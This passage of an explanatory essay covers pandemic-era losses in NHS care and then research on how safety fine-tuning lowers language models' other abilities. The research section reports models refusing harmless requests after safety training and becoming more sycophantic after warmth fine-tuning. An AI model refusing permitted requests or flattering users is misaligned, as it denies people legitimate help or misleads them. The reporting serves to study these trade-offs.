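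The effect was also larger at trusts whose local population was bigger, younger, or more often Black or Asian. The researchers also tested deprivation but report no such pattern. Their explanation is that areas with many old and sick people had more health care per head before the pandemic, and so had more to fall back on. They add that younger people and ethnic minorities may have borne much of the burden. The data can't show this, because they describe the area around a hospital, not the people who died there. Most of the patients who die in a district with many young people may still be old.

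### Other explanations for the deaths

Undetected Covid-19 is the most obvious alternative explanation. A few missed cases could produce 3,058 deaths, which is only 2.4% of the number of deaths with Covid-19 mentioned on the certificate. But for a case to be missed, the patient had to have no recorded Covid-19 diagnosis, and the doctor had to leave Covid-19 off the death certificate even as a suspicion.

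If missed Covid-19 cases explained the link with Covid-19 load, dropping the months with the worst testing should weaken it. It didn't, as the last column of the table shows. In the strictest version of this check, which also allows each trust its own trend over time, the effect of new admissions was about as large as before but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The check can't rule out that missed cases inflated the national total. March and April 2020 contributed between 840 and 1,100 deaths to that total, or about a third, and nobody knows how many of those patients had Covid-19.

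It is harder to rule out that patients arrived sicker. Many people stayed away from hospitals in 2020 because they feared infection or didn't want to be a burden, and someone who waits a day with chest pain is more likely to die, even with good care. Fetzer and colleagues reply that the SHMI predicts each patient's risk from their current state of health, so a late arrival would already have a higher predicted risk.

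This reply doesn't work because the model accounts for whether a patient had a heart attack, but not for how severe it was. NHS Digital's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) is updated* warns that if a trust treats an unusually high share of seriously ill patients with a given condition, the expected number of deaths will not reflect this. Some deaths that the study attributes to worse hospital care may therefore have been caused by delay. Those deaths would also be due to the pandemic, but moving beds and staff back to ordinary wards would not have prevented them.

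If people across the country delayed seeking care by about the same amount, the constant for each month removes the effect from the comparison between trusts. Delay could still bias the estimates if people stayed away longest where Covid-19 was spreading fastest, because hospitals were also fullest there. But adjusting for infections in the local population lowered the estimates only slightly. Delay is also a less likely explanation for the hip fracture results, since few people with a broken hip can put off going to hospital. It probably explains part of the national total and less of the difference between trusts.

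Changes in record-keeping could also distort the model's estimates. If overworked staff had stopped recording patients' other illnesses, the patients would have looked healthier than they were, and the model would have predicted too few deaths. Fetzer and colleagues checked the average number of additional diagnoses per patient and found that it was higher in every twelve-month period that included part of the pandemic than in any earlier period. This rules out a collapse in recording, but a smaller shortfall is still possible because the patients who came to hospital in 2020 may have had more illnesses to record.

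Cancelling operations removed many low-risk patients from the hospitals, which raised the crude death rate. The model takes account of whether an admission was planned, so the cancellations affect its results less.

### Evidence from the United States

Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with English patient records, though doing so could settle both the problem with the year term and the question of severity. The nearest thing to a replication is an American study reported by McKnight's, a trade publication. It covered hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Among those without Covid-19, mortality rose from 9.4% in 2019 to 11.5% between April 2020 and September 2021. As in England, the increase was larger in hospitals with many Covid-19 patients. It was also larger in hospitals with lower quality ratings.

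In *COVID-19 Surges and Hospital Outcomes in the United States* (2022), Weiwei Chen, an economist at Kennesaw State University, used insurance claims to track patient outcomes as hospitals filled with Covid-19 patients. The odds of a patient without Covid-19 dying in hospital rose to about 1.2 times their earlier level, according to Medical Economics' *COVID-19 pandemic hurt hospital care for non-COVID patients*. Chen thought shortages of staff and beds were the main reason.

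Both American studies found an increase of about a fifth, far above the 1.3% that the English total implies. They support the direction of the English result and its link with Covid-19 load, but not its size. American hospitals differ from English ones, and the SHMI's year term may have hidden part of the English increase. Late arrivals also complicate the American evidence. *Study Reveals 30-Day Non-COVID-19 Mortality Rates on the Rise*, another report on the Medicare study, gives sicker patients and overstretched hospitals as two possible causes but does not decide between them.

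### Deaths outside the count

Fetzer and colleagues call 3,058 a lower bound on the deaths that the pandemic caused among patients without Covid-19, because the figure leaves a lot out. The count is incomplete, but it can still be too high for the patients it does cover. NHS Digital's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* also warns against reading the gap between observed and expected deaths at a trust as the number of avoidable deaths.

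The count still has large omissions. It stops 30 days after discharge and covers only deaths, so it leaves out a patient who survived a badly treated stroke with a worse disability. It also leaves out a patient who came in with a broken hip, caught Covid-19 on the ward and died, because the positive test removed the whole stay from the data. People who died without ever being in hospital are missing too, as are those whose cancer went undiagnosed for months and who died of it after the study ended.

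## NHS care delayed, cancelled or never sought

Every month NHS trusts report how many people they treat and how long those people have waited. Fetzer and Rauh used these reports to look for losses that don't show up as hospital deaths. They compared monthly averages from before the pandemic, during the first wave, and from July 2020 to November 2021.

| Average month | Before the pandemic | March to June 2020 | July 2020 to November 2021 |
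|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to accident and emergency (A&E) | 1,325,000 | 911,000 | 1,194,000 |
| A&E visits completed within four hours | 80% | 88% | 76% |
| Completed referrals, patient admitted | 250,000 | 88,000 | 179,000 |
| Completed referrals, patient not admitted | 959,000 | 604,000 | 822,000 |
| Cases waiting for planned treatment | 4.59 million | 4.46 million | 5.44 million |
| Waits for a diagnostic test that were under six weeks | 97% | 56% | 71% |
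| First treatments for cancer | 24,900 | 20,400 | 24,100 |
| Urgent cancer patients treated within 62 days of referral | 78% | 75% | 72% |

A&E visits fell by almost a third in the first wave, and the people who did come got through faster. If departments had been short of capacity, waits should have grown, so most of the fall probably came from people staying away. Some of the missing visits weren't needed, because people in lockdown had fewer accidents and caught fewer infections. The later period looks more like a shortage, because waits were longer than before the pandemic even though there were still 10% fewer visits. By the autumn of 2021, only about 65% of visits ended within four hours, and waits of over 12 hours, once almost unknown, had reached 1%.

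Fetzer and Rauh put the total shortfall in planned care at 5.6 million "missing treatments". They counted completed referrals, but a referral also ends when doctor and patient decide against treatment or when the patient dies waiting, so the number of lost treatments is lower.

The waiting list shrank slightly in the first wave and then averaged about 850,000 cases more than before the pandemic, so most of the 5.6 million missing cases must never have joined it.

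Diagnostic testing recovered slowly. The returns cover 15 kinds of test, including scans, heart tests and camera examinations of the bowel. Before the pandemic, hardly anyone waited more than 12 weeks for a test. At the worst point, about a third of people on the waiting list had waited that long, and the share was still above 10% in late 2021.

### The missing cancer patients

The most quoted figure in the paper is 32,189 cancer patients who should have started treatment and didn't. It comes from the gap between each later period and the pre-pandemic average, which was 4,558 patients a month for the four months of the first wave and 821 a month for the next 17:

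$$4 \times 4{,}558 + 17 \times 821 = 32{,}189.$$

That is about 6% of the treatments expected in 21 ordinary months. The figure is net, so a patient whose treatment slipped from April to September 2020 still counts as treated. The calculation also assumes that the number of treatments would have stayed flat. If it would have risen, as one might expect in an ageing population, the true shortfall is larger. Some of the missing patients may have died of Covid-19 before anyone found their cancer.

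Fetzer and Rauh also found that, in the first wave, specialists saw 32% fewer people whom a GP had urgently referred with suspected cancer. Of those they saw, 92% were seen within the two-week limit, about the same share as before. Patients with an urgent referral were therefore not waiting longer for a first appointment, and the drop came earlier, when people didn't contact a GP or the GP didn't refer them. Even among children, specialist consultations for suspected cancer fell from over 800 a month to less than half that, though there is no reason to think fewer children had cancer.

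The first wave left a shortfall of about 243,000 of these consultations, which was made up over the following 17 months, when there were about 249,000 more than the old average. At the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *31 October 2024* (2024) hearing, an expert witness on bowel cancer said there were signs of catch-up in 2021 and credited frontline staff with getting patients with "red flag" symptoms back into the system.

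Treatments did not catch up to the same extent. Calculated the same way, the shortfall among patients referred urgently, the route the NHS had promised to protect, was about 11,000, only about a third of the total. The other 21,000 or so missing patients would have reached treatment by another route, such as a routine referral or screening.

Fetzer and Rauh also report that 53,068 people with urgent cancers waited longer than the NHS limit of 62 days to start treatment. Before the pandemic, more than a fifth of urgent patients already waited longer than the limit. The monthly averages suggest that if this rate had continued, about 14,000 fewer patients would have started treatment late.

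### Suspended services, absent patients and slower work

These losses had at least three causes, and only the first is capacity diversion in the ordinary sense. The NHS suspended some services to free beds and staff, some patients stayed away from services that were open, and infection control slowed the work that continued.

The suspensions affected planned surgery most. Millions of people across the UK had non-urgent operations cancelled, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*, which Baroness Hallett published in March 2026. People waiting for hip replacements lived in constant pain, and some deteriorated until surgery was no longer possible. Hip replacements fell by 42% in the first year, which left about 44,000 patients without their operation, according to *'Stay at home' COST lives, Covid inquiry finally admits* (Saunders, 2026), a GB News article on the report. The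 term "non-urgent" referred to how long a patient could safely wait at the start, and many waited far longer.

Emergency surgery also fell, although the NHS did not suspend it. Hutchings and colleagues (2022) counted 12,231 emergency surgical admissions in the lockdown weeks of 2020, a third fewer than the 18,428 a year earlier. Postponing planned operations can't directly explain the drop. Some patients must have stayed at home, and doctors may have treated others without admitting them.

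Fear of infection kept some people at home, and the government's slogan, "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives", may have done so too. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) says the slogan may have given people the impression that healthcare was closed, and attendances fell even for heart attacks. Hallett says the slogan was partly meant to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. These patients are hard to classify because nobody took a bed away from them, but the government had asked the public to spare the hospitals, and some people who needed care complied.

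The waiting list does not show why a patient never joined it. Some patients were too frightened to call, but others sought care without being added to it. GPs held more consultations remotely, which may have led them to miss some conditions. Hospitals also turned referrals away. According to the *NHS backlog data analysis* by the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, GP referrals that failed because no appointment slot was available rose from 238,859 in February 2020 to 401,115 in November 2021.

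Infection control reduced capacity without diverting it to other patients. If patients have to sit two metres apart and staff have to clean a scanner after each one, the same machine and radiographer can scan fewer people in a day. A radiology manager at Sherwood Forest Hospitals, quoted by the private hospitals' trade body in IHPN (2021), said the department was short of CT scans, which are detailed X-ray images, both because social distancing had cut its capacity and because intensive care needed more scans for Covid-19 patients. Only the second cause diverted capacity from routine care. A mobile scanner brought the service back to nearly 100% by September 2020.

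These causes can also combine in one patient. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland paused cancer screening, and Hallett links the loss of bowel cancer screening to late diagnoses, longer waits and deaths. Saunders reports about 1,630 more bowel cancer deaths than expected, from delays in diagnosis and treatment. Someone in that group may have missed a screening test, put off calling the GP about a symptom and then waited twice as long as usual for a camera examination, and national totals cannot show how much each of these contributed to the death.

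### What more Covid-19 patients did to a trust's other work

Comparisons between trusts isolate the effect of diverted capacity better than comparisons over time. Fetzer and Rauh tested whether care got worse at trusts when they admitted more Covid-19 patients, using nearly the same regression and adjustments as in the work on excess deaths.

They measured the Covid-19 load as a logarithm, so a coefficient of $\beta$ means the outcome changes by $\beta \ln 2$, or about $0.69\beta$, when a trust's new Covid-19 admissions double. The table shows their results as the change per doubling. For waiting times outside A&E, the load covers two months.

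| Outcome | Change when Covid-19 admissions double | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A&E patients waiting over four hours | up 1.8 percentage points | yes |
| Completed referrals, patient admitted | down 5% | yes |
| Completed referrals, patient not admitted | down 1% | no |
| New referrals | down 1% | no |
| Long waits for a CT scan | up 2.3 percentage points | yes |
| Long waits for all diagnostic tests | up 0.3 percentage points | no |
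| Urgent cancer patients treated after 62 days | up 1.3 percentage points | yes |
| First treatments for cancer | down 1% | no |

The paper's best evidence of diversion is in the second and third rows. Treatment that needed a hospital admission fell when Covid-19 patients arrived, while treatment without an admission hardly changed. The result for admitted patients also holds when load is measured by the number of Covid-19 inpatients or of patients on ventilators. Patients staying away would not explain this well, because new referrals barely changed with the hospital's load and it is unclear why fear would deter only people who needed a bed.

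CT scans fit the same explanation, since doctors used them to assess lung damage from Covid-19. But the CT result is weaker because it appears with only one of the three measures of load, new admissions.

Fetzer and Rauh write that cancer treatments fell significantly as Covid-19 pressure rose, but none of their estimates of the effect on the number of treatments is statistically distinguishable from zero. Their evidence that treatment started later is much stronger. It is therefore fair to blame some of the late starts on crowded hospitals, but the 32,189 missing patients could be missing mostly for other reasons.

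Even the clear results don't fully isolate the effect of diversion. Trusts with more Covid-19 patients also had more staff off sick and had to take more precautions on their wards. The A&E figures also include Covid-19 patients, who may have waited longer than others for a suitable bed.

The regression also leaves out the largest diversion, because comparing trusts measures only the extra loss at hospitals that were busier than the rest. Completed referrals of admitted patients fell by 65% in the first wave, far more than a 5% effect per doubling could plausibly produce. Much of that drop followed a national instruction that reached every trust in the same month, so the adjustment for national changes removes it.

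### Private hospitals and borrowed staff

The NHS tried to make up some of the lost work using beds it had contracted in private hospitals. These hospitals took hardly any Covid-19 patients. On 12 April 2020, at the peak of the first wave, NHS hospitals in England had 18,921 Covid-19 inpatients and private hospitals under the national contract had 52, according to BMJ figures in Medical Xpress (2023). The hospitals' trade body replied that the contract had never been mainly about Covid-19 patients, and that private hospitals were to take them only if the NHS could no longer cope.

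That would have been a good arrangement if the private hospitals had done the operations that the NHS couldn't, but in the spring and early summer of 2020, NHS-funded planned care fell more steeply in private hospitals than in the NHS's own. IHPN's *NHS Partnerships One Year On* (2021) counts over three million NHS operations, consultations, scans, tests and chemotherapy sessions in private hospitals in the first year, including more than 160,000 treatments for cancer and heart disease. These hospitals had treated NHS patients before the pandemic too, so the total doesn't show how much care they added.

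Later growth in private hospital care went mainly to people who could pay. In 2022 private hospitals carried out about 14,000 more hip operations than before the pandemic, but only about 2,000 of the extra operations were for NHS patients, according to *The Covid inquiry is the last chance to get to the bottom* by CHPI, a think tank critical of the contract. Those 2,000 operations did little to offset a loss of 44,000 in one year.

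Staffing limited what the contract could achieve. The BMA points out that the NHS and private hospitals draw largely on the same doctors, so in 2020 the NHS gained operating theatres without the staff to run them. An anaesthetist looking after ventilated patients in an NHS hospital couldn't also anaesthetise a patient for a hip replacement in a private one.

Staffing also limited intensive care. The returning retirees and students helped, but few of them could do the work of an intensive care nurse, and Hallett found that hospitals had to redeploy staff from other areas, which "inevitably had a negative impact" there. From the end of March 2020, one intensive care nurse could be responsible for up to four critically ill patients instead of one. The number of ventilator beds therefore overstates how much care the NHS added, because the increase came partly from moving staff out of other departments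 and partly from giving each patient less of a nurse's time.

### Plans for the next surge

Two of the Inquiry's ten recommendations directly concern capacity. The Inquiry says the four UK governments should plan for extra capacity in urgent and emergency care, including how many staff of each type a surge would need and how to recruit and train them. It also says hospitals should have practical plans to scale up quickly, and each should keep an up-to-date record of details such as its oxygen supply and electrical power. The governments should publish these plans, review them every three years and test them in exercises. The full wording of all ten recommendations is on the Inquiry's page *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations*.

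A third recommendation is for a UK-wide framework on who should get intensive care if it runs out completely. Hallett wanted a timetable for this within six months. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it would "carefully consider the recommendations" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 19th March 2026*, 2026). The Inquiry had listed no formal response by August.

These are mostly plans for expanding in an emergency, not for keeping beds and staff free beforehand. The BMA, quoted in *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*, objected that a service can't expand "when we're running at our limits all the time". It wants more staff and capacity in normal years.

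The objection seems right for patients without the emergency disease. The recommended plans cover redeployment as well as recruitment. A well-rehearsed redeployment would get nurses to intensive care faster, and probably more safely, but it would still take them from other work. General and acute beds in England have been more than 90% full since September 2021, according to the BMA, so there is little spare capacity to absorb the loss. Permanent spare capacity would protect these patients better, but the NHS would have to pay for beds and staff that look idle in most years. Saunders reports that Hallett also wants restarting routine care to be a priority in a future pandemic, which would at least shorten the interruption to that care.

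### The waiting list in 2026

In September 2026 the waiting list for planned treatment in England had 7.38 million cases, covering about 6.24 million people, according to the BMA. In February 2020 it had 4.57 million cases. The typical patient on the list had waited 12.2 weeks, compared with 8 weeks in September 2019.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of the 2.8 million-case difference the pandemic caused. The NHS was already struggling before 2020, and Kirby (2026) notes in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* that it has not met its 18-week target for around a decade. The list also kept growing long after hospitals had resumed planned surgery, and reached its record of 7.77 million in September 2023, according to Newswav's *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives*.

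Some of that late growth could still be due to the pandemic, because people who stayed away in 2020 may have sought care for the same condition in 2022. But the list would also grow if the service had too few staff for an ageing population, and monthly totals don't show why patients joined.

Only about 116,000 of the people now waiting have waited more than a year, so hardly any have been on the list since 2020. The pandemic could still have made current patients' waits longer. If a suspension adds a million cases to a list and hospitals then treat as many patients each month as join, the original million are all eventually treated, but the list stays a million cases longer and each new patient waits behind it. The list shrinks only if hospitals treat more patients than join, and the Health Foundation, a think tank whose analysis Kirby reports, finds that referrals are rising, mostly from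 GPs. If recent trends continue, it expects that in 2029 the NHS will take 35 weeks, not 18, to treat 92% of patients.

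## Experiments: what safety fine-tuning does to other abilities

NHS patients lost care mainly because beds, staff and scanners were busy elsewhere or out of use. A language model can get worse at a task without losing any computing power, because safety training also changes parameters it needs for other work. Researchers have measured this interference, mostly on models that anyone can download. Some found no loss, while in the worst case a model lost two thirds of its score on reasoning tests.

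### How one kind of training undoes another

Training adjusts a model's parameters one batch of examples at a time. For each batch, the training algorithm calculates an error, which is high when the model gives the desired text a low probability, and a gradient, which lists how fast the error would rise if each parameter increased. The algorithm then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error on those examples.

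The same step changes the error on everything else the model does. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, describe this with a standard approximation. Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient for the safety examples, $g_{\text{gen}}$ the gradient for some general ability, such as following instructions, and $\eta$ the size of the step. A safety step changes the error on the general ability by about

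$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{gen}}\rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The safety step also improves the general ability if the total is positive, and makes it worse if the total is negative.

A model with only two parameters might have $g_{\text{safe}} = (1, 2)$ and $g_{\text{gen}} = (1, -1)$. Lowering the first parameter helps with both tasks, but lowering the second helps with safety and hurts the general ability. The dot product is $1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-1) = -1$, so a safety fine-tuning step of size 0.1 raises the error on the general ability by 0.1.

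One such step does little harm. But safety training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and if the training data contain no examples of the general ability, nothing corrects the harm as it accumulates, and the model loses some of that ability, which researchers call forgetting.

Safety training can also limit a model's abilities by using up part of a fixed training budget. If a company has a budget of a million training steps and uses 50,000 of them for safety, it has 50,000 fewer for mathematics or translation. Because of this capacity diversion, the model never learns some things it otherwise would have, even if safety training damages nothing it has already learned.

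Comparing one model before and after safety training can't detect this kind of loss, because the model never had the missing ability. To detect it, a researcher would have to train two models on the same total budget and use part of it for safety in only one. Most of the experiments below compare a model before and after safety training, so they are evidence about interference.

### InstructGPT and the first repairs

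When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, the model's scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Leike writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning reversed most but not all of the drop. This makes sense if interference was the cause, because the pretraining text provides gradients that fine-tuning alone lacked.

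Askell and colleagues first studied the alignment tax in a 2021 paper, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of fine-tuning that uses a reward model, made models forget some of their earlier abilities. Lin and colleagues reduced these losses by merging, which means averaging the parameters of the models from before and after the training.

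Merging can also undo some of the safety gain. In tests by Sun, Zhang and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model, safety training cut the score for following instructions from 64 to 52. Merging raised it to 60, but lowered the score for resisting harmful requests from 96 to 73.

### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, on two safety datasets of 1,000 examples each. The DirectRefusal dataset pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about the request.

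The table gives percentage scores on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
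| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model almost perfectly safe on this test, but left it worse at all three subjects than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced these abilities less, but also improved safety less. Displacement can't explain either result, because the safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors. Interference also worked in the other direction, since reasoning training had made the model much more willing to give harmful answers.

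A low score doesn't prove that the ability is gone. DirectRefusal trains the model on a thousand examples of very brief thinking, so the model may have learned to stop early on mathematics problems it could still solve. The researchers did not test this. The AIME24 results are also uncertain because the test has only 30 questions. The drop from 40% to 30% is a difference of three questions.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models. With DirectRefusal, both lost about 15 points. With SafeChain, the score of one of them, LIMO, fell from 49.5 to 41.4, while the model's share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Calling that result a "tax" is misleading, because the model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer.

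The other model, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, lost only one point after training on SafeChain. The SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues guessed that training does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own writing.

### Safety examples in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues tested this guess on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the table. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, threw out the failed rewrites, and trained it on the rest. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests.

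| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the examples recovered more than half of the loss for two of the datasets and only a little for the third. It probably helps because text the model assigns a low probability has a high error and produces large corrections to many parameters, while text in the model's own style produces smaller corrections. A loss of 9 to 16 points remained even with the rewritten examples.

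Just ten safety examples from DirectRefusal raised the model's share of safe answers from 38% to 89%. Ten examples were also enough to make it refuse about half of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, none of which it had refused before. In a separate test, accuracy on reasoning problems fell from 57% to 16% as Xie and colleagues increased the number of original examples, starting from 100. Much of the damage to reasoning may therefore come from examples that add little safety.

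Xie and colleagues found no loss when they trained with LoRA, a lighter method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. With rewritten examples, the model gave 98.7% safe answers and its reasoning score rose slightly, to 59.2%. With the original examples, LoRA left the share of safe answers unchanged, so that training seems to have had almost no effect. This makes it hard to know how much of the good result is due to the rewriting.

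LoRA doesn't reliably prevent the loss of other abilities. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues used it for two rounds of safety training on Llama 3.1-8B, the model's score for following instructions fell from 67 to 17, a much larger drop than with ordinary fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) examines SafeLoRA, a variant meant to keep a model safe while it learns a new task. SafeLoRA made Llama models safer but consistently less capable. Results on Qwen models were mixed, and one became both less safe and less accurate.

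### Removing the harmful part of each step

If interference comes from conflicting gradients, a developer could remove the conflict before each step. In the two-parameter example, the algorithm subtracts from $g_{\text{safe}}$ the part that lies along $g_{\text{gen}}$:

$$(1, 2) - \frac{-1}{2}\,(1, -1) = (1.5,\ 1.5).$$

The general ability no longer changes, to a first approximation, because $1.5 \times 1 + 1.5 \times (-1) = 0$. The step still achieves 90% of the original safety improvement.

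Sun, Zhang and colleagues applied this to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They estimated the gradients for general abilities from a few hundred examples and recalculated them regularly, because these change as the model changes. The safety training used good answers in the first round and pairs of better and worse answers in the second.

| Model | Following instructions | Knowledge (MMLU) | Coping with altered text | Resisting harmful requests |
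|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, before | 67.3 | 71.1 | 46.3 | 56.6 |
| After ordinary safety training | 43.3 | 69.0 | 34.5 | 99.9 |
| After training with projection | 57.7 | 70.0 | 43.7 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 64.3 | 73.5 | 77.6 | 44.8 |
| After ordinary safety training | 51.9 | 72.1 | 66.9 | 95.5 |
| After training with projection | 64.0 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 97.1 |

The damage varied widely between abilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by one or two points, while Llama's score for following instructions fell by 24. A developer who tracked only MMLU would have concluded that the training had done almost no damage.

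Projection recovered more than half of Llama's loss in instruction-following and nearly all of Qwen's. However, Llama became somewhat less safe than with ordinary training, and Qwen's MMLU score fell slightly further. In a comparison of training times, the first round took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection and 2 hours 56 minutes with it. Mixing in general examples, the method OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, took over four hours. Repairing interference therefore takes computing power that a company could have used for something else.

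The method protects only the abilities that the developer thinks to include. In one test, Qwen scored 3.3% on a very hard set of factual questions before safety training and 1.6% after it. Projection raised the score to 3.2% when it used examples of truthful answers, but only to 1.9% when it used examples of helpful answers.

It may also become less effective as training goes on. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which training on a harmless task makes a model less safe. It argues mainly that training steps that avoid the sensitive directions at first can drift into them later, because the directions shift. Recalculating the directions regularly should reduce this problem, though probably not remove it.

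In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four reasoning models on safety, mathematics, coding and other problems together, and removed any part of the safety gradient that conflicted with the gradient from the other problems. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters all became far safer. Their average scores over five general tests changed from 45.9 to 47.4 for the smallest of the three, from 65.5 to 64.8 for the middle one, and from 73.4 to 73.8 for the largest.

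These averages show almost no tax, but there were losses on some individual tests. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on one of the two coding tests. It would have fallen to 30.1 without the mathematics, coding and other general problems in the training mix, and to 32.5 without projection, so mixing in those problems seems to have helped more than projection on this test.

The fourth model was the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, the only general test reported for it, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Sun, Liu and colleagues write that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their proof shows only that the remaining loss is small if the training steps are small, and it covers only the reasoning abilities included in the training.

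The models also refused more harmless requests. On three sets of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, the original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused about 5%. After safety training it refused 48%, or 22% when the researchers added harmless examples to the training. This is hard to classify because the model may still be able to answer, as with a restriction, but nobody wrote a rule to block these requests. Exams in mathematics or general knowledge would not reveal the problem.

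### Safety text in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues added safety material during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version was also trained on 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. When asked to choose between two actions in such scenarios, the standard model picked the bad one 45% of the time, and the version trained on the synthetic text did so 9% of the time.

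After identical fine-tuning, the standard model averaged 0.49 on seven general tests, and the version with the added safety text averaged 0.45. Two versions that got about a tenth as much safety text, near the end of pretraining, averaged 0.47. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax.

That seems slightly too favorable to the first version, which lost about 8% of its score. On a test of physical common sense, its score fell from 0.66 to 0.55, where guessing would give 0.50. But each version took about 20,000 processor-hours to train, so the researchers trained each only once. Two models trained on the same text in a different order would score somewhat differently, and nobody knows how much of the gap is due to that.

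This experiment does not test displacement either, because the safety text was added to the usual training text. Another of their models is a closer test. The researchers removed every document that their filter flagged for discussing AI, about 9% of the pretraining text, and filled the space with repeats of other documents. This model averaged 0.48. If displacement lowered the score, it did so by about one point, though removing text about AI is a special case and gives only weak evidence about the effect of cutting training time for mathematics.

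### When the tax is zero or negative

Some alignment training makes models better at ordinary tasks. Leike writes that it has sometimes raised scores on several standard tests. People also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. A pretrained model has abilities that are hard to use because it hasn't been trained to help, and fine-tuning makes them easier to use.

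This is a large negative tax, but it comes from training that teaches helpfulness and safety together, so it doesn't show that refusal training alone would help. Most newer experiments start from a model that already follows instructions, so little of this gain is left to measure.

A narrow change in behaviour can also leave other abilities almost intact. *When helpfulness backfires* describes an experiment that fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o mini and Llama 3-8B to reject illogical medical requests. Both models showed negligible losses on ten tests of general and medical knowledge. But when given 20 logical requests, GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12.

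In the experiments that found little or no loss, the developers mixed safety examples with ordinary ones, used text close to the model's own style, or changed the model only slightly. Large losses came mostly from training a model only on refusals that someone else had written. No single experiment varies all of these features, so their relative importance is uncertain.

Other kinds of fine-tuning can cause some of the same damage. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that models became less accurate after fine-tuning for a warm, friendly manner. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. An instruction changes no parameters, so part of this loss must come from the warm behaviour itself and not from forgetting.

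### Whether a trade-off is unavoidable

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, approached the question mathematically. They considered a company that takes an aligned model and trains it for a task, such as coding, while including safety examples so that the model stays safe. Let $G$ be how far the finished model falls short of the best possible performance on the task. They proved that

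$$G \le \lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,|\,\mu(x)\big),$$

where the sum covers only the prompts $x$ that occur in both the safety data and the task data. Here $\lambda$ is the weight that the company puts on safety, and $\hat{D}(x)$ is how common the prompt is in the safety data. The last term measures how much the desired answers differ, with $\hat{\mu}(x)$ for the safety data and $\mu(x)$ for the task data.

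The limit on the loss rises if the company puts more weight on safety or if the two datasets contain different answers to the same prompts. If the datasets have no prompts in common, the limit is zero, so safety fine-tuning causes no loss.

The formula gives the largest possible loss, and the actual loss could be zero even when the datasets overlap. The result therefore doesn't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, despite the paper's title. The proof also assumes that a model can learn the ideal answer to each prompt regardless of what it has learned about other prompts. This rules out the interference described above, in which training on refusals damages mathematical ability even though the datasets share no prompts.

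Chen and colleagues tested the result on Llama-2-7B and found the smallest loss on coding tasks, which overlapped least with their alignment data. But those data were general instructions rather than safety data, so the experiment is better evidence about overlap than about safety.

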